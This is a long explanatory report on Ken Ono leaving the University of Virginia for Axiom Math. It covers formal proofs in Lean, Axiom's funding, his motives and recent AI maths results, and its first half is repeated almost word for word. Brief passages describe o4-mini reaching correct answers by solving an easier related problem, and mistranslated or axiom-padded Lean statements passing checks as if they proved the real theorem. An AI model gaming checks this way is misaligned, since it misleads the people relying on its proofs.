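# Ken Ono's move from the University of Virginia to the AI company Axiom Math

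## Who Ken Ono is, what Axiom Math is, and what is on record about the move

In December 2025 the American number theorist Ken Ono took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI for proving and checking mathematics. His new boss, the company's 24-year-old founder Carina Hong, had been his undergraduate research student.

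### Ono before Axiom

Much of Ono's work in number theory, the study of whole numbers, builds on the work of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician who died in 1920. Ramanujan studied partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. The number 4 has five: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Ramanujan noticed that the number of partitions of 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on is always a multiple of 5, and he found similar patterns for 7 and 11. In 2000 Ono proved that such patterns exist for every prime number from 5 upwards, though most are far more complicated than Ramanujan's.

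He was later one of the main contributors to the proof of the umbral moonshine conjecture, as he recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Umbral moonshine connects certain finite groups (a group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries) to a family of functions called mock modular forms. Ramanujan described the first examples of these functions in his last letter to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy.

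Ono had held senior posts in American mathematics before he joined Axiom. His CV lists chairs at Wisconsin–Madison and Emory before Virginia, where he arrived in 2019 as Thomas Jefferson Professor. He moved to the Marvin Rosenblum chair in 2022. He headed the mathematics department from August 2021 to January 2023, and from October 2022 he also advised the provost, the university's chief academic officer, on science and engineering. From 2018 to 2021 he was a vice president of the American Mathematical Society. His full CV was already 66 pages long when he came to Virginia, according to *Not Just About the Numbers*, a profile in one of the university's magazines (Kettlewell, 2019).

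Ono's connection to Hong comes through his teaching. He has run research programmes for undergraduates since 1998, and more than 300 students have taken part. Hong joined in 2020, while at MIT, and later won the 2023 Morgan Prize, an annual award for undergraduate research. Ten of Ono's students, including Hong, have won the prize, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The math legend who just left academia*, a clipping from a Wall Street Journal report on the move.

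### Proofs that a computer can check

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It generates an answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text so far. When asked for a proof, it may produce a correct one, or one that reads just like a correct proof but contains a false step that someone has to find. Human proofs have the same problem in a milder form, because mathematicians write for other mathematicians and leave out steps they expect readers to fill in.

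A formal proof leaves nothing out. Its author writes it in a language with rules so strict that a computer can check whether each step follows from the ones before. Axiom uses Lean, a programming language made for this. Here is a small example, the fact that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
example (m n : Nat) (hm : ∃ r, m = r + r) (hn : ∃ s, n = s + s) :
    ∃ t, m + n = t + t := by
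  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line takes two whole numbers, m and n, and assumes that each is even, meaning that it is some number added to itself. The second line is the claim that m + n is also some number added to itself. The remaining three lines are the proof. They take the two halves, r and s, give r + s as half of the total, and leave the arithmetic to a built-in routine, "omega". If you change r + s to r × s in the last line, Lean rejects the proof.

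Translating ordinary mathematics into this form is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI does it. The translation is usually far longer than the original. In October 2026 Axiom published a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote the Lean version in 24 days and that it has about 43.1 million lines. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, as well as many misprints and other small errors.

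Formalization also lets mathematicians work together without having to trust one another, because Lean checks each person's work. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, describes mathematicians breaking a problem into small chunks, solving them separately and putting them back together.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what the author meant. This limit matters for Axiom's business. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. A mathematician who forgets this can end up with a valid proof of a theorem they didn't intend. This is part of why autoformalization is hard. Another difficulty, which Hong discusses in TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025), is that an AI has far less formal mathematics to learn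 from than ordinary computer code.

### Axiom and its money

Hong founded Axiom in March 2025, according to Linh's *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* (2026). She had a degree in mathematics and physics from MIT and a master's from Oxford, and had started a doctorate at Stanford. She met Shubho Sengupta, an AI researcher at Meta, at a coffee shop near Stanford, and they spent hours discussing the idea of a model specialising in mathematics. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) presents the two as co-founders. Most later accounts name only Hong as founder and describe Sengupta as chief technology officer.

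The company says it aims to build an "AI mathematician" that proposes new conjectures and proves them. Its main tool is AxiomProver. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, a researcher types in a problem in ordinary language, AxiomProver translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step.

There isn't much of a market for theorems, and Axiom has planned from the start to sell to other customers. In October 2025 the uses it hoped for included financial calculations, trading algorithms and the design of aircraft and computer chips. By March 2026 its sales pitch centred on checking software written by AI. An ordinary test checks a program's results on some inputs, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. This is attractive when AI tools produce code faster than anyone can read it. Menlo Ventures, the company's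 lead investor, said code that "frequently works" is "a terrifying standard" for infrastructure and finance.

The case is good, but some of the publicity overstates it. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) credits Axiom with "mathematical certainty" that an AI-written function will always return the correct answer. But someone has to write down what the function should do, and if that description is wrong, as in the 2 − 3 problem, the proof will certify the wrong program. Verification doesn't provide certainty, but it could be worth a lot of money because a human has to get only the description right instead of the whole program.

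Axiom has raised $264 million in two rounds. The venture firm B Capital led the first, of $64 million, in October 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. Menlo Ventures, which had joined that round, led the second, of $200 million, in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, including the new money. In July 2026 the data site TrueUp still listed the March round as the latest. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reported early in 2026 that Axiom had no revenue.

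The rise in Axiom's valuation from $300 million to $1.6 billion in five months reflects investors' hopes for the field at least as much as their hopes for Axiom. Harmonic, a rival that also works on provably correct mathematics, reached a valuation of $1.45 billion in January 2026. Ono holds shares in Axiom, so he has a financial stake in its success.

### The dates

Axiom publicly announced itself on 2 October 2025. The next evening, Ono spoke to a student debating society on the University of Virginia campus about how he became a mathematician. The Cavalier Daily's *Ken Ono shares his path to becoming an expert of mathematics* (2025) described him as a professor and the provost's adviser.

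According to his CV, Ono started at Axiom in December 2025. That month he told his Facebook friends that he was "taking leave from UVA" for an adventure in mathematics and AI, and Ben Cohen reported the move in The Wall Street Journal. Cohen wrote that Ono was the company's 15th employee and that he negotiated his title, "founding mathematician," with "chief math guy" as another option. Despite the title, Ono did not found Axiom, which was about nine months old when he arrived.

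Ono continued advising Virginia's provost for a few more weeks, until January 2026, according to his CV. He also planned to keep supervising his research students there remotely, according to *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia*, a report on the swimming news site SwimSwam, where he was known for his work with the university's team. The latest record of him at Axiom is from October 2026, in the credits of the finite simple groups project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists Ono as a mathematical contributor and Hong, under her given name Letong, as principal investigator.

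### Did he leave, or take leave?

Published accounts differ, sometimes within a single article, on whether Ono is leaving his university position or taking leave from it. According to the Journal's headline, he was leaving academia, but Cohen wrote more carefully in the article that Ono was on extended leave and had no plans to return. SwimSwam used "Taking Leave" in its headline but wrote in the article that he "is leaving his tenured position".

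Some of the confusion comes from Ono's own remarks, not only from journalists. He wrote on Facebook, "This isn't a goodbye to UVA, just a new chapter." But in an undated interview with Hoo You Know, a careers newsletter for Virginia students, he said, "In 2025, I left UVA to be a Founding Mathematician". People talk like this about jobs they are on leave from, so I wouldn't draw a conclusion from either remark.

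## Who Ken Ono is, what Axiom Math is, and what is on record about the move

In December 2025, the American number theorist Ken Ono took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI for proving and checking mathematics. His new boss, the company's 24-year-old founder Carina Hong, had been his undergraduate research student.

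### Ono before Axiom

Number theory is the study of whole numbers, and much of Ono's work in it builds on that of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician who died in 1920. Ramanujan studied partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. The number 4 has five of them: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Ramanujan noticed that the number of partitions of 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on is always a multiple of 5, and he found similar patterns for 7 and 11. In 2000 Ono proved that such patterns exist for every prime number from 5 upwards, though most are far more complicated than Ramanujan's.

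He was later a main author of the proof of the umbral moonshine conjecture, as he recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Umbral moonshine connects certain finite groups (roughly, collections of symmetries) to mock modular forms, functions whose first examples Ramanujan described in his last letter to the mathematician G. H. Hardy.

Ono's CV lists chairs at Wisconsin–Madison and Emory before Virginia, where he arrived in 2019 as Thomas Jefferson Professor. He moved to the Marvin Rosenblum chair in 2022. He headed the mathematics department from August 2021 to January 2023, and from October 2022 he also advised the provost, the university's chief academic officer, on science and engineering. From 2018 to 2021 he was a vice president of the American Mathematical Society. His full CV was already 66 pages long when he came to Virginia, according to *Not Just About the Numbers* (Kettlewell, 2019),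 a profile in one of the university's magazines.

Ono is connected to Hong through his teaching. He has run research programmes for undergraduates since 1998, and more than 300 students have attended. Hong took part in 2020, while she was at MIT, and later won the 2023 Morgan Prize, an annual award for undergraduate research. Ten of Ono's students, including Hong, have won it, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The math legend who just left academia*, a clipping from a Wall Street Journal report on the move.

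### Proofs that a computer can check

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It writes an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. When someone asks it for a proof, the result may be correct, or it may read exactly like a correct proof but contain a false step that somebody then has to find. Human proofs have the same problem in a milder form, because mathematicians write for other mathematicians and leave out what they expect the reader to fill in.

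A formal proof leaves nothing out. Its author writes it in a language with rules so strict that a computer can check whether each step follows from the ones before. Axiom uses Lean, a programming language made for this. Here is a small example, the fact that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
example (m n : Nat) (hm : ∃ r, m = r + r) (hn : ∃ s, n = s + s) :
    ∃ t, m + n = t + t := by
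  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line takes two whole numbers, m and n, and assumes that each is even, meaning that it is some number added to itself. The second line is the claim that m + n is also some number added to itself. The remaining three lines are the proof, which takes the two halves, r and s, gives r + s as half of the total, and leaves the arithmetic to a built-in routine, "omega". Lean rejects the proof if r + s in the last line is changed to r * s.

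Translating ordinary mathematics into this form is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI does it. In October 2026 Axiom published a Lean formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the Lean version has about 43.1 million lines and that dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced it in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, besides misprints and other small slips.

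Formalization also changes how people can work together. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes breaking a problem into small chunks, solving them bit by bit and putting them back together. Collaborators don't have to trust each other, because Lean has checked each chunk.

But Lean's guarantee has a limit that matters for Axiom's business. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement is what the author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. A mathematician who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one intended. That is part of why autoformalization is hard. Another reason is that there is far less formal mathematics than ordinary computer code for an AI to learn from, which Hong discusses in TWIML AI's *Building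 an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025).

### Axiom and its money

According to Linh's *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* (2026), Hong founded Axiom in March 2025. She had a degree in mathematics and physics from MIT and a master's from Oxford, and had gone on to doctoral study at Stanford. At a coffee shop near Stanford, she met Shubho Sengupta, an AI researcher who had worked at Meta, and they spent hours discussing a model that would specialise in mathematics. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) describes the two as co-founders. Later accounts tend to name only Hong as founder and list Sengupta as chief technology officer.

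The company says it wants to build an "AI mathematician" that comes up with new conjectures and proves them. Its main tool is AxiomProver. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, a researcher enters a problem in ordinary language, AxiomProver translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step.

The market for theorems is small, and Axiom has had other customers in mind from the start. In October 2025 the hoped-for uses included financial calculations, trading algorithms and the design of aircraft and computer chips. By March 2026 the sales pitch centred on checking software written by AI. An ordinary test checks a program on some inputs, while a formal proof can cover every possible input, which is attractive when AI tools write code faster than anyone can read it. Menlo Ventures, the company's lead investor, has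 said that code that "frequently works" is "a terrifying standard" for infrastructure and finance.

The case for verification is good, but some of the publicity overstates it. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) credits Axiom with "mathematical certainty" that an AI-written function will always return the correct answer. But someone has to specify what the function should do, and if that specification is wrong, the proof will certify the wrong program. Verification could still be worth a lot of money, because it reduces what a human has to get right from the whole program to its specification.

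Axiom raised $264 million from investors in two rounds. The venture firm B Capital led the first, which raised $64 million in October 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. Menlo Ventures, which had joined that round, led the second, which raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, including the new money. In July 2026, the data site TrueUp still listed the March round as Axiom's latest. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reported early in 2026 that Axiom had no revenue.

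The rise in Axiom's valuation from $300 million to $1.6 billion in five months therefore reflects investors' hopes, probably for the field as much as for the company. Harmonic, a rival that also works on provably correct mathematics, reached a valuation of $1.45 billion in January 2026. Ono holds shares in Axiom, so he has a financial interest in its success.

### The dates

Axiom announced itself publicly on 2 October 2025. The next evening, Ono spoke to a student debating society at the University of Virginia about how he became a mathematician. The Cavalier Daily's *Ken Ono shares his path to becoming an expert of mathematics* (2025) described him as a professor and the provost's adviser.

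Ono's CV lists his job at Axiom as starting in December 2025. That month he wrote on Facebook that he was "taking leave from UVA" for an adventure in mathematics and AI, and Ben Cohen reported the move in The Wall Street Journal. Cohen wrote that Ono was the company's 15th employee and settled on the title "founding mathematician" after being offered "chief math guy". Despite the title, Ono did not found Axiom, which was about nine months old when he arrived.

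Ono continued advising Virginia's provost for a few more weeks, until January 2026, according to his CV. He also planned to keep supervising his students there remotely, according to *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia*, a report on the swimming news site SwimSwam. The site covered him because of his work with the university's swim team. In October 2026 he was still credited on Axiom's work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists Ono as a mathematical contributor and Hong, under her given name Letong, as principal investigator.

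### Did he leave, or take leave?

Published accounts differ on whether Ono is leaving his university post or taking leave from it, sometimes within a single article. The Journal's headline described Ono as leaving academia, but Cohen wrote more carefully in the article that he was on extended leave and had no plans to return. SwimSwam put "Taking Leave" in its headline but wrote that he "is leaving his tenured position".

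Journalists' accounts differ on whether Ono has left UVA, and so do his own remarks. On Facebook he wrote, "This isn't a goodbye to UVA, just a new chapter." In an undated interview with Hoo You Know, a careers newsletter for Virginia students, he said, "In 2025, I left UVA". People do talk like this about jobs they are on leave from, so neither remark is strong evidence of his status.

The more formal records point to Ono being on leave from the University of Virginia. His CV lists the Rosenblum chair as running from 2022 to the present, alongside the Axiom job. In the spring of 2026 he described himself as on leave from the chair, and his entry for that term's teaching was "I am on leave of absence". Physics Today used the same phrase in April. In August 2026 the university's mathematics department still listed him as Marvin Rosenblum Professor. That listing is weaker evidence because it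 was out of date. It also listed him as the provost's adviser, a post he had given up seven months earlier.

Nearly all the evidence that Ono is on leave comes from Ono himself. But he is in a position to know, and the university would soon object if a professor kept publicly claiming a chair he had resigned. "On leave from Virginia" is therefore an appropriate description.

Cohen may still be right about Ono's plans, since a professor can be on leave with no intention of coming back. Ono's earlier move from Emory to Virginia may be a precedent. His CV lists him at Emory until 2020 and at Virginia from 2019, and he never went back to Emory, though the overlap may only reflect how academic years fall. Neither the CV nor the department's listing gives a date for his return.

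"Left academia" is harder to defend, even as a loose description of how Ono now spends his time. He arranged to supervise students remotely, and his CV lists him as editor-in-chief of three mathematics journals and a member of the National Academies' board on mathematics education.

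## The reasons Ono gave, and how far they can be checked

Ono has explained the move in several interviews, most of them given after he joined Axiom. By then he had a decision to justify and a company to represent, so he may have made the events of 2025 sound neater than they were. But he also spoke on camera and to a reporter around the time of a May 2025 meeting in Berkeley, where he says his view of AI changed. Those earlier statements don't entirely match his later recollections.

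### The meeting in Berkeley

The meeting was for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute that runs it, wanted to finish the hardest part, called Tier 4. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, funded the project, and its role had already caused some bad feeling. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the first 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known the details.

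About 30 mathematicians came to Berkeley on 17 and 18 May to complete a list of 50 research-level problems. Ono was one of five judges, responsible for number theory, according to Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, and he also worked for the institute as a freelance consultant. The participants split into groups by field and tested their problems on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out long intermediate working before it answers. A problem that o4-mini couldn't solve earned its author $7,500. Each problem had to have a definite answer, such as a large whole number, that a computer could check and nobody could easily guess, so the model didn't have to prove anything.

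Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* made the weekend famous. That Saturday night, Ono gave o4-mini what he described as an open, PhD-level question in number theory. The model spent two minutes on the literature, wrote that it would try a simpler "toy" version first, and produced a correct solution within about ten minutes. It added that no citation was needed because "the mystery number was computed by me!" Early the next morning, Ono warned the other participants on Signal. "That's what a scientist does," he told the magazine. "That's frightening." The group eventually found ten questions the model could not solve.

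"Open" normally describes a question that nobody has answered. Participants were supposed to write problems they could solve themselves, so Ono probably meant that the answer wasn't in print.

Some participants thought the press had exaggerated. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025) drew on comments from five other mathematicians, including Ono's fellow judge Ravi Vakil. The meeting was hardly secret, since Epoch AI had advertised it on social media and the nondisclosure agreement covered only the problems. Participants who read the model's working sometimes found that it had reached the right answer by solving a much easier related problem. Asok wrote that this would earn a failing grade in an exam. The models showed no aptitude for geometry and couldn't, for example, draw a diagram of a knot and manipulate it. Stories of solved problems also spread between groups,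 which created "a kind of echo effect".

None of this contradicts what Ono saw, and Asok's examples of failure don't come from number theory. But it means that one impressive answer on one evening is weak evidence for Ono's statement to Scientific American that these models were in some ways already outperforming "most of our best graduate students in the world".

The first scores were low. In July 2025 o4-mini led all models on Tier 4 with 6.3%, as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. That figure undersells the model a little, because Epoch AI had paid people to find problems that o4-mini, specifically, would fail. On the easier tiers it could already compete with people. In a contest at MIT, it beat the average of eight teams of strong undergraduates and subject experts, though not the teams' combined score, according to Epoch AI's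 *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

Scores on Tier 4 have since risen. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Those scores are for a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI had repaired 12 of the 50 problems and dropped another 7 because of errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's privileged access doesn't explain the rise, since Anthropic scored higher without it. Because the top scores leave little room for improvement, Epoch AI announced a new test in September 2026 made up of 68 problems that nobody has solved, listed in *AI in math*.

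### How sceptical was he?

In April 2026 Ono told Physics Today that he had gone to Berkeley "very skeptical that AI could be useful for research in mathematics". But in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview filmed five or six hours into the meeting, he said that he already used AI in his research to find papers he had missed and, increasingly, as "a discovery tool". He predicted that the mathematicians would go home thinking of AI as a copilot. He had also spent about two and a half years in discussions at Virginia about preparing the university for the future, including for AI.

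It may be possible to reconcile the two accounts. Someone can use a chatbot to find papers and still doubt that it can reason, and the filming probably took place before o4-mini solved his problem that night. His surprise seems real. But in the later account he arrives as a doubter, despairs for two months and then realises that AI can be a helper, while in the film he already calls it a helper on the first day.

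Even then, he underestimated how quickly models would improve. He hoped they would score zero on the new problems "for quite some time", though he doubted they still would in 2030. Their score rose above zero within two months.

### Four reasons for going

The most personal reason is grief. Ono told Physics Today that he was depressed in June and July 2025 because his "bread and butter" now seemed available at a few keystrokes. The model had read all his papers, and his next paper would largely draw on the same 30 years of thinking. "My identity has changed," he said in the summer of 2026 in YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine*. Nobody else can check how he felt, but the film from Berkeley contains an early hint of it. In it, he said he had been looking back at his moments of insight and wondering whether he had only done what neural networks do, "but just biologically".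 He called this humbling but also "quite liberating", so either the low mood came later or he didn't show it on camera.

Grief explains why Ono wanted a change, but he gives a second reason for working on the technology that caused it. He says AI will take over the routine part of research and leave people more time for the creative part. He estimates that about two-thirds of a research paper restates or frames what the field already knows. AI can find the references and write many of the lemmas, the small theorems used to prove a big one.

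Ono likes to compare language models to librarians. He told Physics Today that they are "the most awesome librarians you could ever face", but asked whether you would want your librarian to be your neurosurgeon. Such a librarian has read everything but still makes mistakes, so someone has to check the answers, which is Axiom's business. In his interview with Hoo You Know, Ono argued that pure mathematicians are useful to AI because they insist on proving what they claim.

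He also said there that models now answer niche questions easily, because they can quickly find the five or six relevant papers, but that they get lost where the literature is "crazy saturated". Asok reported nearly the opposite from Berkeley, where the models could find suitable lemmas when the literature on a subject was dense enough. Ono may have been thinking of looking up an answer and Asok of building an argument. Either way, the librarian comparison is a rough guide to what the models can do.

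This second reason is also incomplete, because a professor who believes that AI will free mathematicians for creative work can use AI at a university, as Ono was already doing. Ono said he moved to a company because he wanted wider influence. He asked himself whether he would serve science better by joining the AI movement than by writing "20 more papers" for readers in his own field. That comparison somewhat understates his old job, in which he also trained PhD students (35 over his career) and advised the provost. But the wish for wider influence fits his record better than his other reasons do, since he had been taking on work beyond his own research for years before he heard of Axiom.

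The fourth reason is the state of American universities in 2025. The Trump administration was cutting and freezing research grants. In late June Virginia's president, James Ryan, announced his resignation under pressure from the Justice Department over the university's diversity programmes. Ono was then advising the provost, so he had reason to follow these events closely, and they may have made leaving easier. But when Physics Today asked him what had changed, he talked only about AI. The timing doesn't show how much the politics mattered, because Ryan's announcement came in the same two months that Ono says AI had made him depressed.

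### Salary and shares

Ono presents the move as a matter of purpose rather than money. He told Physics Today that Axiom pays him a salary similar to his old one, and he has said he turned down offers of more money.

But a start-up also pays in shares. Physics Today's article of 29 April 2026 originally reported Ono as saying that he had no equity in Axiom. On 1 May the editors corrected this, noting that he had "since clarified that he has shares in the company". They didn't say whether Ono had misspoken or the magazine had misunderstood him. He supplied the correction himself within two days, so the episode is poor evidence that he was hiding anything.

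The value of Ono's shares is unknown because the size of his holding isn't public. At the $1.6 billion valuation Axios reported, a 0.1% stake would be worth $1.6 million on paper. Ono joined when the latest valuation was $300 million, so if he received his shares on arrival, their paper value rose roughly fivefold within months. He couldn't have counted on that in December 2025, and shares in a private company are hard to sell and can end up worthless. Still, start-ups offer shares because people hope for gains like this.

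His salary therefore shows only that he didn't move for a bigger pay cheque. Turning down richer offers doesn't settle whether money motivated him either, because the value of Axiom's offer depended on what he thought its shares might be worth later. He could also have hoped to make money from Axiom and still meant everything he said about purpose.

### The last 3 to 5%

One part of Ono's reasoning can be tested more strictly. He told Physics Today that in the summer of 2025 he took "some comfort" in the last 3–5% of the effort needed to finish a theorem, when a mathematician has to find "an elegant new argument" or do a difficult calculation that a language model "can't look up". The figure is a guess about effort, not pages of proof. Ono was recalling his thoughts, not making a forecast, but he gave no sign in April 2026 that he had dropped the idea.

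Three weeks after that interview appeared, OpenAI announced a result on the unit distance problem. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a set of a given size can be exactly one unit apart on a flat surface. He conjectured an upper limit, and most mathematicians believed him. An internal OpenAI model found a way to arrange points so that the number of pairs exceeds his limit. It used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

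A librarian could not have looked up that argument, though a defender of Ono might reply that the tools were already in print. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's mathematical results up to August into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. But much good human mathematics also uses known techniques in new ways. Ono told YesPress that genius includes recognising a pattern in one field and carrying it into another, and by that standard the unit distance result is the kind of work he thought was safe.

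AI may take over the hard calculation too. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that some proofs are taxing because a person has to keep so many things in mind at once, and that AI has the advantage there. He works for the company that built the model, but the construction supports his claim.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is a still harder case for Ono, who had worked on it himself. In the Berkeley film, he dreamed that AI might reveal a pattern that would prove it, or at least establish some of its consequences. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

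Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* makes clear that Alpöge's expertise mattered a great deal. He steered Claude through repeated attempts. But his help came early, whereas Ono's picture would put the human help near the end. Alpöge wrote that near the end "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled" and left him behind. Other results needed no such guidance, including the 377 that OpenAI had released in October, nearly all from a simple prompt.

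The claim that a model cannot finish a proof is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it may be true of particular problems. The day before Alpöge's announcement, Quanta described the search for certain rare elliptic curves (equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b) as an example of AI's current limits.

Two of Ono's other beliefs hold up better. One is that people still have work to do once a proof exists. Mathematicians substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks. Alpöge's attempts to get Claude to write a readable version of his proof came to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code, and he admitted that he hadn't yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The other is Ono's remark in Berkeley that mathematicians will never be obsolete because AI "doesn't know how to generate good questions". Neither proof is a test of this, because Erdős and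 Riemann had posed the questions.

The results of 2026 strengthen the case for Ono's decision to join Axiom in one way and weaken it in another. Mathematicians could accept 17 million lines that nobody had read only because a computer could check them, which is a better argument for Axiom's kind of work than any Ono had in 2025. But his hope that AI would do the routine work and leave the creative part to people now looks much less realistic. Students challenged him about their future when he spoke in Berkeley in September 2026. He had already given up part of that hope by that summer, when he told YesPress, "If our goal is always to stay ahead of AI ..."

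## What Ono does at Axiom, from his own description and the published papers

Ono doesn't write code at Axiom, so much of the wider influence he wanted depends on code that other people write. "I'm not an engineer," he told Physics Today in April 2026. He said he spends a lot of time thinking about how successful practices in mathematics might become executable code, and he explains to the engineers how mathematicians work. He had written three internal papers for them in the week before the interview.

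Linh says Ono's duties also include devising problems that demand a deep understanding of new mathematics, setting benchmarks for Axiom's system, and helping to steer its models. Ono had some practice at this from judging problems in Berkeley. He also speaks for Axiom in the press.

Axiom's internal papers aren't public, so the best outside evidence of his work is the research published under his name. Most of it tests AxiomProver on questions other mathematicians had left open.

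### How AxiomProver produces a proof

*Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the files in a run of AxiomProver. The mathematicians supply two. The first, task.md, states the problem in ordinary language. The second contains only the line "lean-4.26.0", which specifies the version of Lean, since a proof that works in one version may fail in another. Without hints or corrections, AxiomProver then writes problem.lean, which states the problem in Lean, and solution.lean, which contains the proof.

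A separate program then confirms that solution.lean proves the statement in problem.lean. It also checks for the word "sorry", which marks an unfinished part of a Lean proof, and for new axioms, which would let a prover assume what it was supposed to prove. The solution had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Axiom ran these checks with its own toolkit, AXLE, which anyone can use for free. The public repository for a later paper, Axiom Math's *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, gives instructions for checking the proofs with Lean's comparator instead, so outsiders don't have to rely on Axiom's software.

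Finally, people write a paper that other people can read, and they did this without AI for the two papers discussed next. A Lean proof follows whatever route suits the software, so the authors have to work out the idea behind it and then explain it.

Here, AxiomProver finds the argument and the mathematicians write the framing. This is nearly the reverse of what Ono had hoped for, which was that AI would do the routine part of a paper.

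Axiom released a second tool, Axplorer, in March 2026. The company says the tool searches for rare mathematical objects, such as the network with the most connections possible without a loop of four.

### When the translation is wrong

No checker can tell whether problem.lean matches the original question, and subtraction isn't the only way the two can differ. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives another example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless translator might write this for Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The translated statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

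Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, but nobody will get a proof of it past the checker, so someone should notice the mistake. A translation that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the translator had accidentally covered only the case n = 3, an argument known for centuries would pass every check, and the result would look like a proof of the whole theorem.

An AI company benefits when readers interpret "checked in Lean" generously. OpenAI released about 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026. According to the same post, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

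### The Chen–Gendron conjecture

About a month after starting at Axiom, Ono attended the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual conference in the United States. There Dawei Chen, a geometer at Boston College, brought him a conjecture that he and Quentin Gendron had been unable to prove. (Another of the paper's authors, Evan Chen, works at Axiom.)

Chen and Gendron study k-differentials, which give a surface a flat geometry except at a few cone-shaped points. They wanted to calculate the spin parity, an even-or-odd label that helps tell families of k-differentials apart. For surfaces shaped like a sphere or a doughnut, they reduced the problem to a question about whole numbers. Numerical evidence suggested the answer, and in 2022 they published their geometric theorems assuming it was right.

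The question goes like this. Take an odd number k, and a number n such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Now count the pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂ that meet these conditions:

- both lie between 1 and (k − 1)/2;
- their sum is at least (k + 1)/2;
- b₂ and n × b₁ leave the same remainder when divided by k.

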